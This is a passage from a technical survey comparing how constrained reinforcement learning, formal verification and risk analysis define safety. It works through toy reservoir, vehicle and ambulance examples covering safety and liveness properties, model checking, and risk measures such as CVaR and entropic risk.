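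A simpler approach is to ration the budget as the system runs. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left, tightens the resulting limit in dense or changing traffic, and blocks any action whose cost would exceed it. This limit is easy to compute, but it can be much stricter than the original budget. With seven overflow days allowed over the next 365 days, the limit is about 0.02 a day, so the filter would block every action with a cost of 1 until roughly the last week. In four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate was 0.082 for a policy with no filter and 0.007 with the filter. Since the comparison was with no filter at all, the result supports filtering in general more than it supports this way of setting the limit.

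### Safety during training and afterwards

Each of the seven formulas describes one policy, but a learning agent goes through many policies before it settles on one. An agent could flood the valley two hundred times while it learns and never again afterward, and its final policy would satisfy even the strictest constraint in the table. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats violations during training and violations by the final policy as separate quantities. In a simulated task where a robot hand turns a pen, CPO dropped the pen about 6,700 times.

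A table by Wachi, Shen and Sui shows which algorithms guarantee safety during training and which only after it. Of the algorithms that learn by acting and are meant to limit expected total cost, only DOPE guarantees safety during training. Five guarantee it only once learning has converged, and the rest, including CPO, have no guarantee. Of the eight meant to keep the cost at each step within a fixed limit almost surely, seven guarantee safety during training.

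One reason is that an agent can check a limit on the next step before it acts if it can predict the cost, whereas checking an average over whole runs requires a good estimate of what its policy will do later. However, the comparison is not quite fair to the expected-cost methods. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues point out that guarantees during training often rest on strong assumptions, such as knowing in advance how the system responds to each action.

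García and Fernández point out that an agent needs some outside knowledge to avoid every danger while it learns. Researchers can supply demonstrations, a teacher who gives advice, or a cautious starting policy. They can also train the agent on recorded data, which poses no risk during training because the agent takes no actions, although someone had to take actions to collect the data. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes varying the budget during training to reduce violations.

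Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues use an emergency stop. Their agent estimates the cost of each action along with a margin of error, and considers only actions whose estimated cost plus margin is within the current limit. If it reaches a state with no such action, it stops and returns to the start, and the learning algorithm penalises the action that led there. The penalty is smaller when the estimates are uncertain, since the stop may have been unnecessary. In simulated navigation tasks, this method stayed within the limit in every episode, including during training. CPO and a Lagrangian method repeatedly exceeded it, even after converging, and Sauté RL exceeded it in some episodes. The new method's final reward was lower than that of the others.

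The guarantee assumes that the emergency stop works from every state. In a simulator, the stop is a reset button. The car 39 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s would need something that stops it faster than its brakes can. The assumption therefore removes the states where failure is unavoidable from the problem, and finding those states is most of the work in control theory. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that emergency stops can be expensive in remote or hazardous places, and suggest that future agents learn to return on their own.

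### Exploring with a way back

An older definition makes the ability to return the whole meaning of safety. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that standard exploration methods assume ergodicity, meaning that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A helicopter that has crashed cannot do this. They therefore call an exploration policy δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

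P( the agent gets home from wherever it is when recalled ) ≥ δ.

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings. The agent must use the same return policy in every world it considers possible. Knowing that one of two routes home is open, for example, doesn't help the agent if it can't tell which.

Moldovan and Abbeel argue that a list of safe states and actions cannot replace this definition. In their counterexample, two policies take the same first action and pass through the same state, but one gets home with at least 80% probability and the other is certain to get stuck. They also prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Their algorithm instead enforces a stricter condition that it can compute.

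One test of safe exploration used a simulated rover and a real map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. An ordinary explorer did this almost at once, and scored 3,214 on a measure of how much the rover learned about the terrain. The safe explorer had to keep the probability of being able to return at or above a set level, δ. It scored 7,680 with δ at 0.98 and 35,975 with δ at 0.70. Some caution therefore helped the rover learn more, because a stranded rover learns nothing more, but requiring certainty of return made exploration impossible.

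However, a policy that can always return may still do harm. In the toy reservoir, the water level always recovers from an overflow, so every policy, including always holding, is δ-safe even with δ at 1. Control theory can err in the other direction, since an invariant safe set may include a rover parked forever at the bottom of a crater. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta et al., 2016) requires both safe states and a safe way back. On a smaller area of simulated Martian terrain, its method explored over 80% of what the rover could safely reach, while an explorer that ignored the way back soon had nowhere safe to go.

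### Limiting the peak cost

A limit of 10 on total cost treats ten steps that cost 1 each the same as one step that costs 10. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) propose limiting the highest cost in a run instead. In its strict form, this constraint requires that no state the policy could reach costs more than the limit b, which is the same as the almost-sure limit on each step.

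The strict form is hard to evaluate and can be pessimistic, so they work with a recursion for the value of a state:

V(s) = average over actions of [ (1 − γ) c + γ max{ c, E[ V(next state) ] } ].

It resembles the reachability recursion from control theory, but it averages over disturbances instead of assuming the worst one. The two versions of the peak constraint are equivalent only when nothing is random.

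Mukhopadhyay and colleagues show that Lagrange multipliers can fail here, even in a tiny problem. An agent can leave for a reward of 4 and no cost, or stay for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5 and then choose again. The limit on V is 0.4 and γ is 0.9. The best permitted policy of the kind they consider leaves with probability 0.2 at each step and earns about 25.7. Staying forever earns 80 but breaks the limit, and leaving at once earns 4. Whatever the multiplier, one of these two extremes beats the best permitted policy, so nothing makes a method that only adjusts the multiplier settle on that policy. In the reservoir example, every mixture at least tied with the extremes at the right multiplier.

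The example also shows that the constraint can allow the single large violations it was meant to rule out. The permitted policy stays on the first step in 80% of runs, and each of those runs has a peak cost of 0.5, above the limit of 0.4. The policy satisfies the constraint because the other 20% of runs have zero cost, which brings the average peak down to exactly 0.4.

To avoid multipliers, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues minimise the larger of two quantities, the violation of the limit and a scaled-down measure of lost reward. They prove that an exact solution earns at least as much reward as the best permitted policy and exceeds the limit on V by no more than a chosen tolerance. They also plan for the worst model in a set, in case the simulator is wrong. When they changed the strength of gravity in a simulated pole-balancing task, their policy had a peak cost of zero, while one trained with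 multipliers broke the limit. They have not yet proved that their training procedure converges to an exact solution.

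## How does formal verification define safety?

In formal verification, a safety property requires that something never happens, whether or not it would hurt anyone. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced both terms for programs that run several processes at once. The processes can interleave their steps in too many orders to test them all, so Lamport wanted proofs, and safety and liveness properties need quite different ones.

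Lamport took the terms "safety" and "liveness" from the theory of Petri nets, which are diagrams of parallel activity in which tokens move from place to place. In a later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, he writes that the terms have formally very different meanings there. For example, liveness of a Petri net is not a liveness property in Lamport's sense.

### Violations that nothing can undo

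The usual formal definitions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property as a set of infinite trajectories, namely those that meet the requirement. If a program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property P is a safety property if

for every trajectory σ outside P, there is a step i such that σ(0), …, σ(i) followed by β is outside P for every continuation β.

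In words, every violating trajectory has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. If the requirement is that a reservoir never overflows, that beginning ends on the first day of overflow. P is a liveness property if

for every finite sequence of states α, there is a continuation β such that α followed by β is in P.

A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of states. Alpern and Schneider quote Cicero in a footnote: "While there's life there's hope." In *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, Lamport (2019) gives the example of requiring a variable x to equal 3 at some point. However long x has had other values, the next state could still satisfy the requirement.

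The continuation β can be any sequence of states, including one that the system could never produce. The car 39 m from the obstacle can no longer avoid a collision, but it does not violate "never hit the obstacle" until it actually hits, because in one continuation it stops instantly. The definition allows this physically impossible continuation because it classifies requirements, regardless of the car's braking ability. A control theorist's invariant safe set, by contrast, depends on what the car can do.

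Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Suppose a dam's gate must stay shut until a warning siren sounds, and the siren must eventually sound. This requirement is not a liveness property, because if the gate opens too early, nothing that happens later can repair the violation. It is not a safety property either, because if the gate stays shut and the siren never sounds, no finite beginning of the system's run shows the violation. It combines a safety property, that the gate stays shut until the siren sounds, with a liveness property, that the siren eventually sounds.

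Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given any property P, let S contain every trajectory whose finite beginnings all have continuations in P. S is a safety property and contains P. Let L contain every trajectory that is in P or outside S. The trajectories in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

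The distinction between safety and liveness is useful mainly because the two kinds of property need different kinds of proof. Once engineers know which kind a requirement is, they know how to start proving it. The theorem does not show that safety and liveness are the natural building blocks of all requirements, although it is sometimes read that way. The same paper proves that any property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as the system has at least two states.

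### Safety properties and harm

Alpern and Schneider give first-come-first-served as one example of a safety property. Suppose an ambulance dispatcher takes a call about a sprained ankle, then one about a heart attack, and sends the only ambulance to the heart attack. The dispatcher has probably saved a life, but has violated the property at a definite moment, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. An ambulance service that never sends anybody satisfies the property, because it never serves a later caller before an earlier one.

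The requirement that every caller eventually gets an ambulance is a liveness property. If the ambulance never comes, the caller may die, but nobody could detect a violation from the service's records, because at every moment the ambulance could still be on its way. Whether a requirement is a safety or a liveness property depends on how it is written, not on what is at stake. If the specification had listed a caller's death as a state to avoid, the same death would violate a safety property.

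A deadline also changes the classification. If every caller must get an ambulance within 15 minutes, the violation occurs when the fifteenth minute ends, and an ambulance that arrives later does not repair it. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes that a response within a time limit has many characteristics of safety because time keeps moving. A badly built model could break this assumption by fitting infinitely many events into the first ten minutes. The deadline would then never arrive, and no finite record would show that the ambulance had missed it.

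Engineers may prove that a system will eventually respond without proving how soon. This guarantee is weak by itself, since an ambulance that arrived in a thousand years would satisfy it. They prove it partly because it is often easier to establish than a time limit, and partly because a system that never responds will miss any deadline.

### Requirements as formulas

Verification researchers often write requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until". With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the examples above become

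G ¬overflow

(¬open) U siren

G (call → F ambulance).

The first formula is a safety property, the second is the mixed requirement about the gate, and the third is a liveness property. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) also describes signal temporal logic, which has explicit time limits and works with continuous quantities such as distance. In that logic, the 15-minute deadline is G (call → F[0,15] ambulance). Signal temporal logic can also score how well each run satisfies a formula. If the formula requires some margin to always stay positive, the score is the smallest margin in the run, the same score that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability uses for the car and the obstacle.

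G ¬overflow is an invariant, a condition one can check in each state separately. The control theorist's requirement to stay out of the failure set is also an invariant. Other safety properties depend on history. For example, whether the gate may open now depends on whether the siren sounded earlier. An engineer can turn such a property into an invariant by adding a variable that records whether the siren has sounded, much as Sootla and colleagues added the remaining cost budget to the state.

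A misplaced negation can turn a safety property into a liveness property. Tumova and colleagues give a formula for a robot that must survey a kitchen, recharge regularly, stay within wifi range and avoid an epoxy floor. They write the last requirement as ¬G epoxy, which means "not always on the epoxy". A robot that leaves the epoxy once satisfies this formula, even if it later returns many times. The correct formula is G ¬epoxy, which means "always off the epoxy". The typo is harmless in a tutorial, but a proof that a real robot satisfied the wrong formula would be valid even if the robot drove on the epoxy.

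### What model checkers and theorem provers do

A model checker is a program that decides whether every run of a system model satisfies a given formula. Suppose a reservoir starts at level 0 and overflows at level 3. Each day brings zero or one unit of rain, and the gate releases one unit whenever the level is 2. From level 0 the reservoir can stay at 0 or rise to 1, from level 1 it can stay or rise to 2, and from level 2 it can stay or fall to 1. The model checker follows these transitions until it finds no new levels. It never reaches level 3, so G ¬overflow (the reservoir never overflows) holds in all of the model's infinitely many runs.

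If a day can bring two units of rain, the model checker finds a counterexample in which the level rises from 0 to 2 on the first day and, despite the open gate, from 2 to 3 on the second. A counterexample to a liveness property has to be infinite, but in a finite model the checker can report it as a loop. With at most one unit of rain a day, for instance, the requirement that the reservoir eventually empties after rain fails, because daily rain could keep the level at 2 forever.

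*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) outlines the general method for checking whether a system satisfies a formula. The model checker negates the formula and builds an automaton, a simple machine that reads a run step by step, to accept exactly the runs that violate the original formula. It then searches for a run that the automaton accepts and the system allows. If there is none, the system satisfies the formula.

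Theorem provers work with proofs instead of listing states, so they can handle systems with infinitely many states. Lamport's 1977 paper describes a formal proof as one detailed enough for a computer to check. In its first example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b messages, and another takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages n always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. The proof works for any buffer size and shows that a condition holds at the start and that no single step can make it false. Control theorists use the same argument for forward invariant sets.

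The condition 0 ≤ n ≤ b alone is too weak for this argument. If the buffer is full and the first process is about to add a message, the condition holds but fails one step later. The program never reaches this state, because the process checks for room first, but the proof has to establish that. Lamport therefore uses a stronger condition, which also guarantees room whenever the process is about to add a message. Control theorists strengthen d ≥ 0 to d ≥ v²/(2a) for the same reason.

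Proofs of liveness typically use a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of callers ahead in a queue, which can drop only finitely many times before it reaches zero. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) gave a formal basis for the rule that liveness needs this kind of argument and safety needs an invariance argument. A stability proof with a Lyapunov function is similar to a liveness proof, but the function can fall forever without reaching zero, for example by halving repeatedly.

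### Bounding the probability of a violation

Few engineers can prove that a dam will never overflow under any rainfall. Probabilistic model checking asks for the probability of an overflow instead. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the method to algorithms from the 1980s for checking randomised programs. A typical requirement, in a logic called PCTL, is

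P≤0.05 [ F≤30 overflow ],

which means that the probability of an overflow within 30 days is at most 5%. It is the chance constraint of reinforcement learning in another notation.

If the operator of the toy reservoir always holds the water back, with a 2% chance of an overflow each time, the probability p(k) of at least one overflow within k days is

p(k) = 0.02 + 0.98 p(k−1), with p(0) = 0.

This gives about 45% for 30 days, so the policy fails the requirement by a wide margin. In a Markov decision process, a model checker can find the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could produce, here 45% for always holding and zero for always releasing. It can also look for a policy that meets the requirement. Holding on two of the 30 days carries a risk of just under 4%, and holding on three carries almost 6%. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues,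 2026) shows how to extract policies from Markov decision processes with Storm, one of the main tools for this work.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of Bluetooth that used models with more than 10 billion states. Another team compared two airbag system designs against safety standards and identified what caused the violations. Engineers can also use the method to assess safety integrity levels. This brings verification much closer to the safety engineer's idea of risk, at least when the event in the formula is harmful. The calculation gives only the event's probability, so engineers have to assess its severity separately.

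In a model with finitely many states, a safety property that holds with probability one holds in every possible run. This is because a violation takes only finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has nonzero probability. A liveness property can hold with probability one and still fail in some possible run. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, heads eventually comes up with probability one, even though an endless sequence of tails is possible.

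### Averages within a run and across runs

A limit on an average is harder to classify than a limit on a single event. In *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) imagine an observer who watches one run of a computer system responding to requests and tries to refute claims about its response times. The observer can refute a limit on the longest response time as soon as one response exceeds it. But no finite observation can refute a limit on the long-run average, because enough fast responses later could bring the average back under the limit.

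Discounted sums behave more like the maximum, since distant steps barely change the total. When costs are never negative, a discounted total that exceeds its budget stays above it. Reinforcement learning constraints that must hold almost surely, whether on total cost or on the cost at each step, therefore express safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) compares two one-second limits on mean response time, one for each run and one for all runs together. Only the first is a property of individual trajectories. A system that responds in half a second in 99% of its runs and in 20 seconds in the other 1% has a mean of about 0.7 seconds, so it meets the overall limit. If that limit were a set of acceptable trajectories, the set would have to include both kinds of run. A second system with the same two kinds of run in equal proportions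 would then pass too, even though its mean is above 10 seconds.

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Their formula for the mean response time averages the set of all response times, which strictly speaking leaves out how often each one occurs. The example above depends on those frequencies, and they later show how to include probabilities in the model.

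The constraint in a constrained MDP also limits an average across runs. In the toy reservoir with a budget of 0.1, a policy that always holds exceeds the budget, while one that holds with a probability of 56% on each normal day stays within it. But any record the first policy could produce in a month, even one with several floods, could also have come from the second, so no record of a single run can show that a policy has broken the constraint. Because Alpern and Schneider's terms apply only to properties of single trajectories, the constraint is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. The exception is a budget of zero, which forbids any cost in any possible run and so amounts to a safety property.

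Clarkson and Schneider also extend safety and liveness to hyperproperties, by imagining an observer who can restart the system and watch a finite number of runs, each for a finite time. The limit on mean response time is then a form of liveness, because however slow the responses have been so far, further runs with many fast ones could bring the mean down. A limit on the longest response time in each run would be a safety property, but it is stricter, and the system with a mean of 0.7 seconds would fail it.

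Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014), in *Probably Safe or Live*, classify properties differently by considering the whole tree of possible futures, with a probability on every branch. They class a limit such as "the probability of reaching b by way of a is at most 0.5" as a safety property, because if the probability exceeds 0.5, it does so within some finite depth of the tree. A limit of "less than 0.5" is neither safety nor liveness, since the probability could converge to exactly 0.5 without reaching it at any finite depth. By the same reasoning, a limit on expected total cost would be a safety property of the tree, because the expected total can only grow with depth.

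These results are consistent because they assume different evidence. Clarkson and Schneider's observer sees runs, while Katoen and colleagues assume access to exact probabilities, which have to come from a model. An engineer with a correct model can refute a claim about expected cost by calculation. If the engineer has only the system's logs, they can gather statistical evidence against the claim but can't produce a counterexample.

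The distinction also matters when someone restricts what a system can do. If every run of a system satisfies a property of single trajectories, removing runs cannot make the system violate that property, but it can make the system violate a hyperproperty. For example, removing the fast runs from the system with a mean of 0.7 seconds leaves only the 20-second runs, which raises the mean to 20 seconds. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but a version that can only output the secret bit always reveals it.

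Finkbeiner lists robustness as another hyperproperty, because it compares a system's behavior with and without a disturbance. Hyperproperties can be very hard to check when they involve probabilities. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) introduced a logic for expressing them, but no algorithm can decide every question the logic can express. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) identified a large class of questions that only compare the probabilities of different events, which algorithms can decide, often efficiently.

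One example from Gerlach and colleagues is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin toss from a biased coin: toss twice, keep the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. The method is exactly fair if the bias never changes. Gerlach and colleagues let the probability of one side vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from toss to toss. They proved automatically that the method is then no longer exactly fair, but that the probabilities of the two results differ by at most 0.1.

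## How does each field measure risk?

When a system is uncertain, the same policy can lead to different costs. Limiting the cost, or choosing the policy with the lowest cost, requires a single number that summarises all the possible costs. Wang and Chapman sort the ways of calculating this number into three overlapping paradigms. The risk-neutral paradigm uses the average cost, and the worst-case paradigm uses the highest cost that the allowed disturbances could cause. The risk-averse paradigm uses measures between these two, such as the average cost over the worst 5% of outcomes.

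Robust control and reachability analysis consider the worst case, while stochastic control and most reinforcement learning are risk-neutral. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, also class verification as risk-neutral. That fits probabilistic model checking but not ordinary model checking, in which a single bad run fails a system. Wang and Chapman list verification papers under both worst-case and risk-neutral approaches. According to Akella and colleagues, researchers often developed these two older approaches for mathematical rather than practical reasons, because they could solve the resulting equations exactly.

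A limit on a probability is also risk-neutral, however strict it is, because the probability of an event is the average of a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A designer who allows one collision in a million trips is risk-neutral in this sense, though few people would use the word that way.

### Three meanings of "risk"

Wang and Chapman give the example of a city's stormwater network, which can release a mixture of rain and untreated sewage when it overflows. An engineer could reasonably call any of three numbers its risk:

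- the probability of a harmful event, such as releasing more than some threshold volume next month;
- a risk functional of the volume released, meaning a rule that turns its whole distribution into one number, such as the average over the worst 1% of cases;
- the probability that the network violates a specification, such as staying below the threshold until the month's second storm.

Only the risk functional depends on how much sewage escapes beyond the threshold. Wang and Chapman consider measuring this amount essential where engineers can reduce overflow but not eliminate it. The third number can be high even when nobody is in danger, as with the ambulance dispatcher's first-come-first-served rule. The safety engineer's definition includes severity, so it is closest to a risk functional, provided that the cost measures harm.

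### Seven measures of one cost

Suppose a reservoir operator's plan for the season has a 1% chance of causing a flood that does $50 million of damage, and otherwise costs nothing. Z is the plan's cost in millions of dollars, E is the average and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[Z] | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | square root of E[(Z − E[Z])²] | about 4.97 |
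| Mean-variance, with λ = 1 | E[Z] + λ × variance | 25.25 |
| 5% value-at-risk (VaR) | smallest z for which P(Z > z) ≤ 0.05 | 0 |
| 5% conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) | minimum over s of s + E[max(Z − s, 0)] / 0.05 | 10 |
| Entropic risk, with θ = 0.1 | (1/θ) ln E[e^(θZ)] | about 9.1 |
| Worst case | highest cost that can occur | 50 |

A plan with an uncertain cost can have the same mean cost as a plan that is certain to cost half a million. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether passengers would be happy to hear that their self-driving car does not crash on average. A designer could keep using the mean and assign a higher cost to crashes. Majumdar and Pavone call this "cost function hacking" and warn that a careless choice of cost can make a robot behave irrationally.

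Variance measures how widely the cost spreads above and below its mean. Wang and Chapman consider it unsuitable for floods because it also counts water levels far below average, which do no harm.

The 5% VaR is zero because the chance of any damage is only 1%, and it would still be zero if the flood did $50 billion of damage. The 0.5% VaR is 50. The 5% VaR stays within a limit exactly when the probability of the cost exceeding that limit is at most 5%, so a VaR limit is a chance constraint.

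CVaR averages the worst 5% of outcomes. In this example, a fifth of those outcomes are floods and the rest cost nothing, so the CVaR is 10. If a flood were twice as expensive, it would be 20. Akella and colleagues also describe CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the VaR, but that works only if the cost has zero probability of exactly equalling the VaR. Here the VaR is zero and no cost is below it, so this method would average every outcome and give 0.5.

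Entropic risk, also called exponential utility, weights each outcome by an exponential of its cost. With θ = 0.1, a flood has about 148 times the weight of a season without one. The result approaches the mean as θ shrinks and the worst case as θ grows, and is already about 45 at θ = 1. (Wang and Chapman use a different scale and sign, so θ = 0.1 here is −0.2 in their notation.)

Engineers usually interpret entropic risk as roughly the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. For the flood, this approximation gives 1.7, while the exact value is 9.1, because the approximation is accurate only when θ times the variance is small. Wang and Chapman had seen no paper that calculated the approximation's error for an autonomous system. In their earlier experiments, making the criterion more risk-averse sometimes raised both the mean and the variance of the cost.

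### Coherence

In 1999 Philippe Artzner and three co-authors proposed four axioms for measuring financial risk. They called a measure ρ coherent if, for any costs Z and Z′, it satisfies:

- monotonicity: if Z is never higher than Z′, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′);
- translation invariance: ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c for any fixed cost c;
- positive homogeneity: ρ(bZ) = bρ(Z) for any b ≥ 0;
- subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′).

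Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should assess risk by the same rules. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes owners deposit enough money to cover whatever their robot might do, and they treat the size of the deposit as the risk. A robot that always costs less than another should not need a larger deposit, and a guaranteed extra cost of $100 should raise the deposit by exactly $100. They add two axioms. If two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their total should equal the sum of their risks, and two costs with the same distribution should have the same risk. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different levels, including the mean and the worst case.

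Mean-variance fails monotonicity, which requires that a controller that never costs more than another is not rated riskier. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, four disturbances are equally likely. One controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 across them, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first never costs more, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with about 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimises this sum picks the second. Mean-variance does satisfy translation invariance, although Majumdar and Pavone say it does not. A fixed extra cost raises the mean by exactly that amount and does not change the variance.

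VaR is not subadditive, which means the VaR of a total cost can exceed the sum of the individual VaRs. Suppose six independent reservoirs each have the flood risk described above. Each has a 5% VaR of zero, but the chance that at least one of them floods is 5.9%, so the 5% VaR of the total cost is 50. A regulator who checked the VaR of each dam separately would find no risk. The individual CVaRs add up to 60, which is more than the CVaR of 51.5 for all six together, so adding them does not understate the combined risk. Majumdar and Pavone note that international banking regulators decided in 2014 to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk.

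Entropic risk fails both positive homogeneity and subadditivity. If the flood did $100 million of damage instead of $50 million, the entropic risk would rise from 9.1 to 54. Majumdar and Pavone justify homogeneity by saying that multiplying every cost by the same number only changes the units. This argument is weak because a flood that does twice the damage is a different event, while a change of currency would only require a matching change in θ. A town that can absorb the first loss but not the second might well consider the second more than twice as bad.

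The case for subadditivity also has gaps. Majumdar and Pavone interpret it to mean that running two robots together is at most as risky as running them separately, but two robots in one room can collide. This doesn't refute the axiom, which concerns the sum of two given costs, because a collision changes the costs themselves. But it does mean that the claim about robots doesn't follow from the axiom. Majumdar and Pavone also give the example of a humanoid robot that might incur one penalty for leaning over and another for looking away from its target. Nobody can run these two tasks separately, so it is unclear what comparing their separate risks would mean. They suggest that low-level control may need different axioms.

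The argument for the risk axioms assumes that every cost has a price in money. An engineer who refuses to put a price on a death can still use conditional value at risk (CVaR), but would need another justification for the axioms.

### Risk aversion as distrust of the model

Every coherent measure equals the highest average cost over some set of probability distributions. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) uses this fact to connect CVaR with robustness. For CVaR at level α, an imaginary opponent may multiply the probability of each outcome by any factor up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still sum to one. At α = 5% the largest factor is 20, so the opponent raises the chance of the flood from 0.01 to 0.20. The average cost becomes 0.20 × 50 = 10, the same as the CVaR.

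An engineer who trusts the model but fears bad luck can therefore end up with the same policy as one who cares only about the average outcome but suspects that the model could understate probabilities by a factor of 20. Neither is protected against outcomes to which the model assigns zero probability, because multiplying zero by 20 still gives zero.

Entropic risk has a similar interpretation, except that the opponent may choose any probabilities and pays for changing them:

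(1/θ) ln E[e^(θZ)] = maximum over Q of { average of Z under Q − (1/θ) D(Q, P) }

Here P is the original distribution, Q is the opponent's, and D is their relative entropy, a standard measure of how far Q departs from P. With θ = 0.1, the opponent's best choice is to raise the chance of the flood to about 60%. This raises the average cost to 30, and subtracting the penalty of about 21 for changing the distribution leaves 9.1. Akella and colleagues also use a coherent relative of this measure, entropic value-at-risk, which sets a fixed limit on the relative entropy instead of penalizing it. Entropic value-at-risk is never lower than CVaR at the same level, and at the 5% level it is about 38 for the flood.

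The same trade-off connects risk-sensitive control to H-infinity control, which limits how much a system amplifies disturbances. Suppose a gust w is random with a standard normal distribution and causes an error of g × w, and let the cost be the squared error. The average of e^(θ × cost) is finite only if

g² < 1/(2θ).

H-infinity control requires the squared error to be at most γ² times the squared gust, which means g² ≤ γ². When γ² = 1/(2θ), the two conditions match except at the boundary. With θ = 0.1, for example, the error must be less than about 2.2 times the gust. A more risk-averse designer chooses a larger θ, which gives a smaller γ. Researchers first worked out this connection for linear systems with squared costs and normally distributed noise. Wang and Chapman cite a 1999 paper that links exponential utility to worst-case control in systems with finitely many states.

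### Changing course halfway

Most systems make many decisions in a row, and a risk measure that works well for a single decision can make successive decisions contradict each other. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give a small example in which outcomes are rewards, so the lowest are the worst. An agent receives 2 with a probability of 90%. Otherwise it reaches a fork, where it can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble with a 90% chance of winning 1 and a 10% chance of losing 2. The agent judges each option by the average of its worst 10% of outcomes.

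At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly those in which the agent reaches the fork. These average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 if it gambles there and 0 if it takes the certain option, so it plans to gamble. At the fork, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes are a loss of 2, so it takes the certain 0 instead, although nothing unforeseen has happened. An agent would make the same choice at both points if it used the mean (the gamble) or the worst case (the certain option).

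This problem is called time inconsistency. A plan can also exceed a risk limit because of bad news, even when the measure is time-consistent. If a storm raises the chance of a flood from 1% to 10%, the mean cost rises from 0.5 to 5, and a plan that met a limit of 1 no longer does. The plan then needs review, but the mean isn't flawed. With a time-consistent measure, if one option is no riskier than another in every situation that could arise tomorrow, it is also no riskier today. Majumdar and Pavone describe a failure in the opposite direction, in which a robot rejects a plan at the start even though the plan would be acceptable in every state the robot could reach one step later.

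One remedy is to judge risk only from the starting point and commit to the resulting plan. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the agent uses the worst 10% of outcomes at the start and the plain average at the fork. Chow and colleagues implement this remedy by adding the current risk level to the state.

The agent then takes more risk after bad luck. Gagne and Dayan simulated one that could reach a goal worth 3, quit at a loss of 2, or fall into lava and lose 15. At a level of 18%, the committed agent kept heading for the goal even from the row beside the lava, where an agent starting fresh would have quit. This gives the best result as judged at the start. But a dam operator who followed the same logic would take more risks when the reservoir was already in trouble, and people downstream might not accept the earlier plan as a justification.

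The method of Chow and colleagues is too cautious after some kinds of good luck. Its imaginary opponent gives some favourable histories a probability of zero, and if one of them happens anyway, the policy minimises the worst-case cost from then on. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) shows that this caution is unnecessary, and proposes minimising the average cost in those situations while keeping the CVaR at its best value.

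Majumdar and Pavone prefer a different remedy, nested risk, which applies the measure at every step to the risk calculated for the next one. This guarantees time consistency but can be extremely cautious. Suppose the 1% flood requires a storm and then a jammed gate, each with a probability of 10%. Once the storm has come, the 5% CVaR is 50, because the probability of a flood is now above 5%. At the start, the probability of facing that risk of 50 is also above 5%, so the nested 5% CVaR is 50, while the ordinary CVaR is 10. Ordinary CVaR lets the opponent multiply probabilities by up to 20 over the whole run, while nested CVaR allows a new factor of up to 20 at every step.

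In a variant of Gagne and Dayan's example, the nested agent accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5. Wang and Chapman add that the result is hard to relate to any particular safety requirement. Majumdar and Pavone concede that interpretability is lost and leave open whether this can be avoided.

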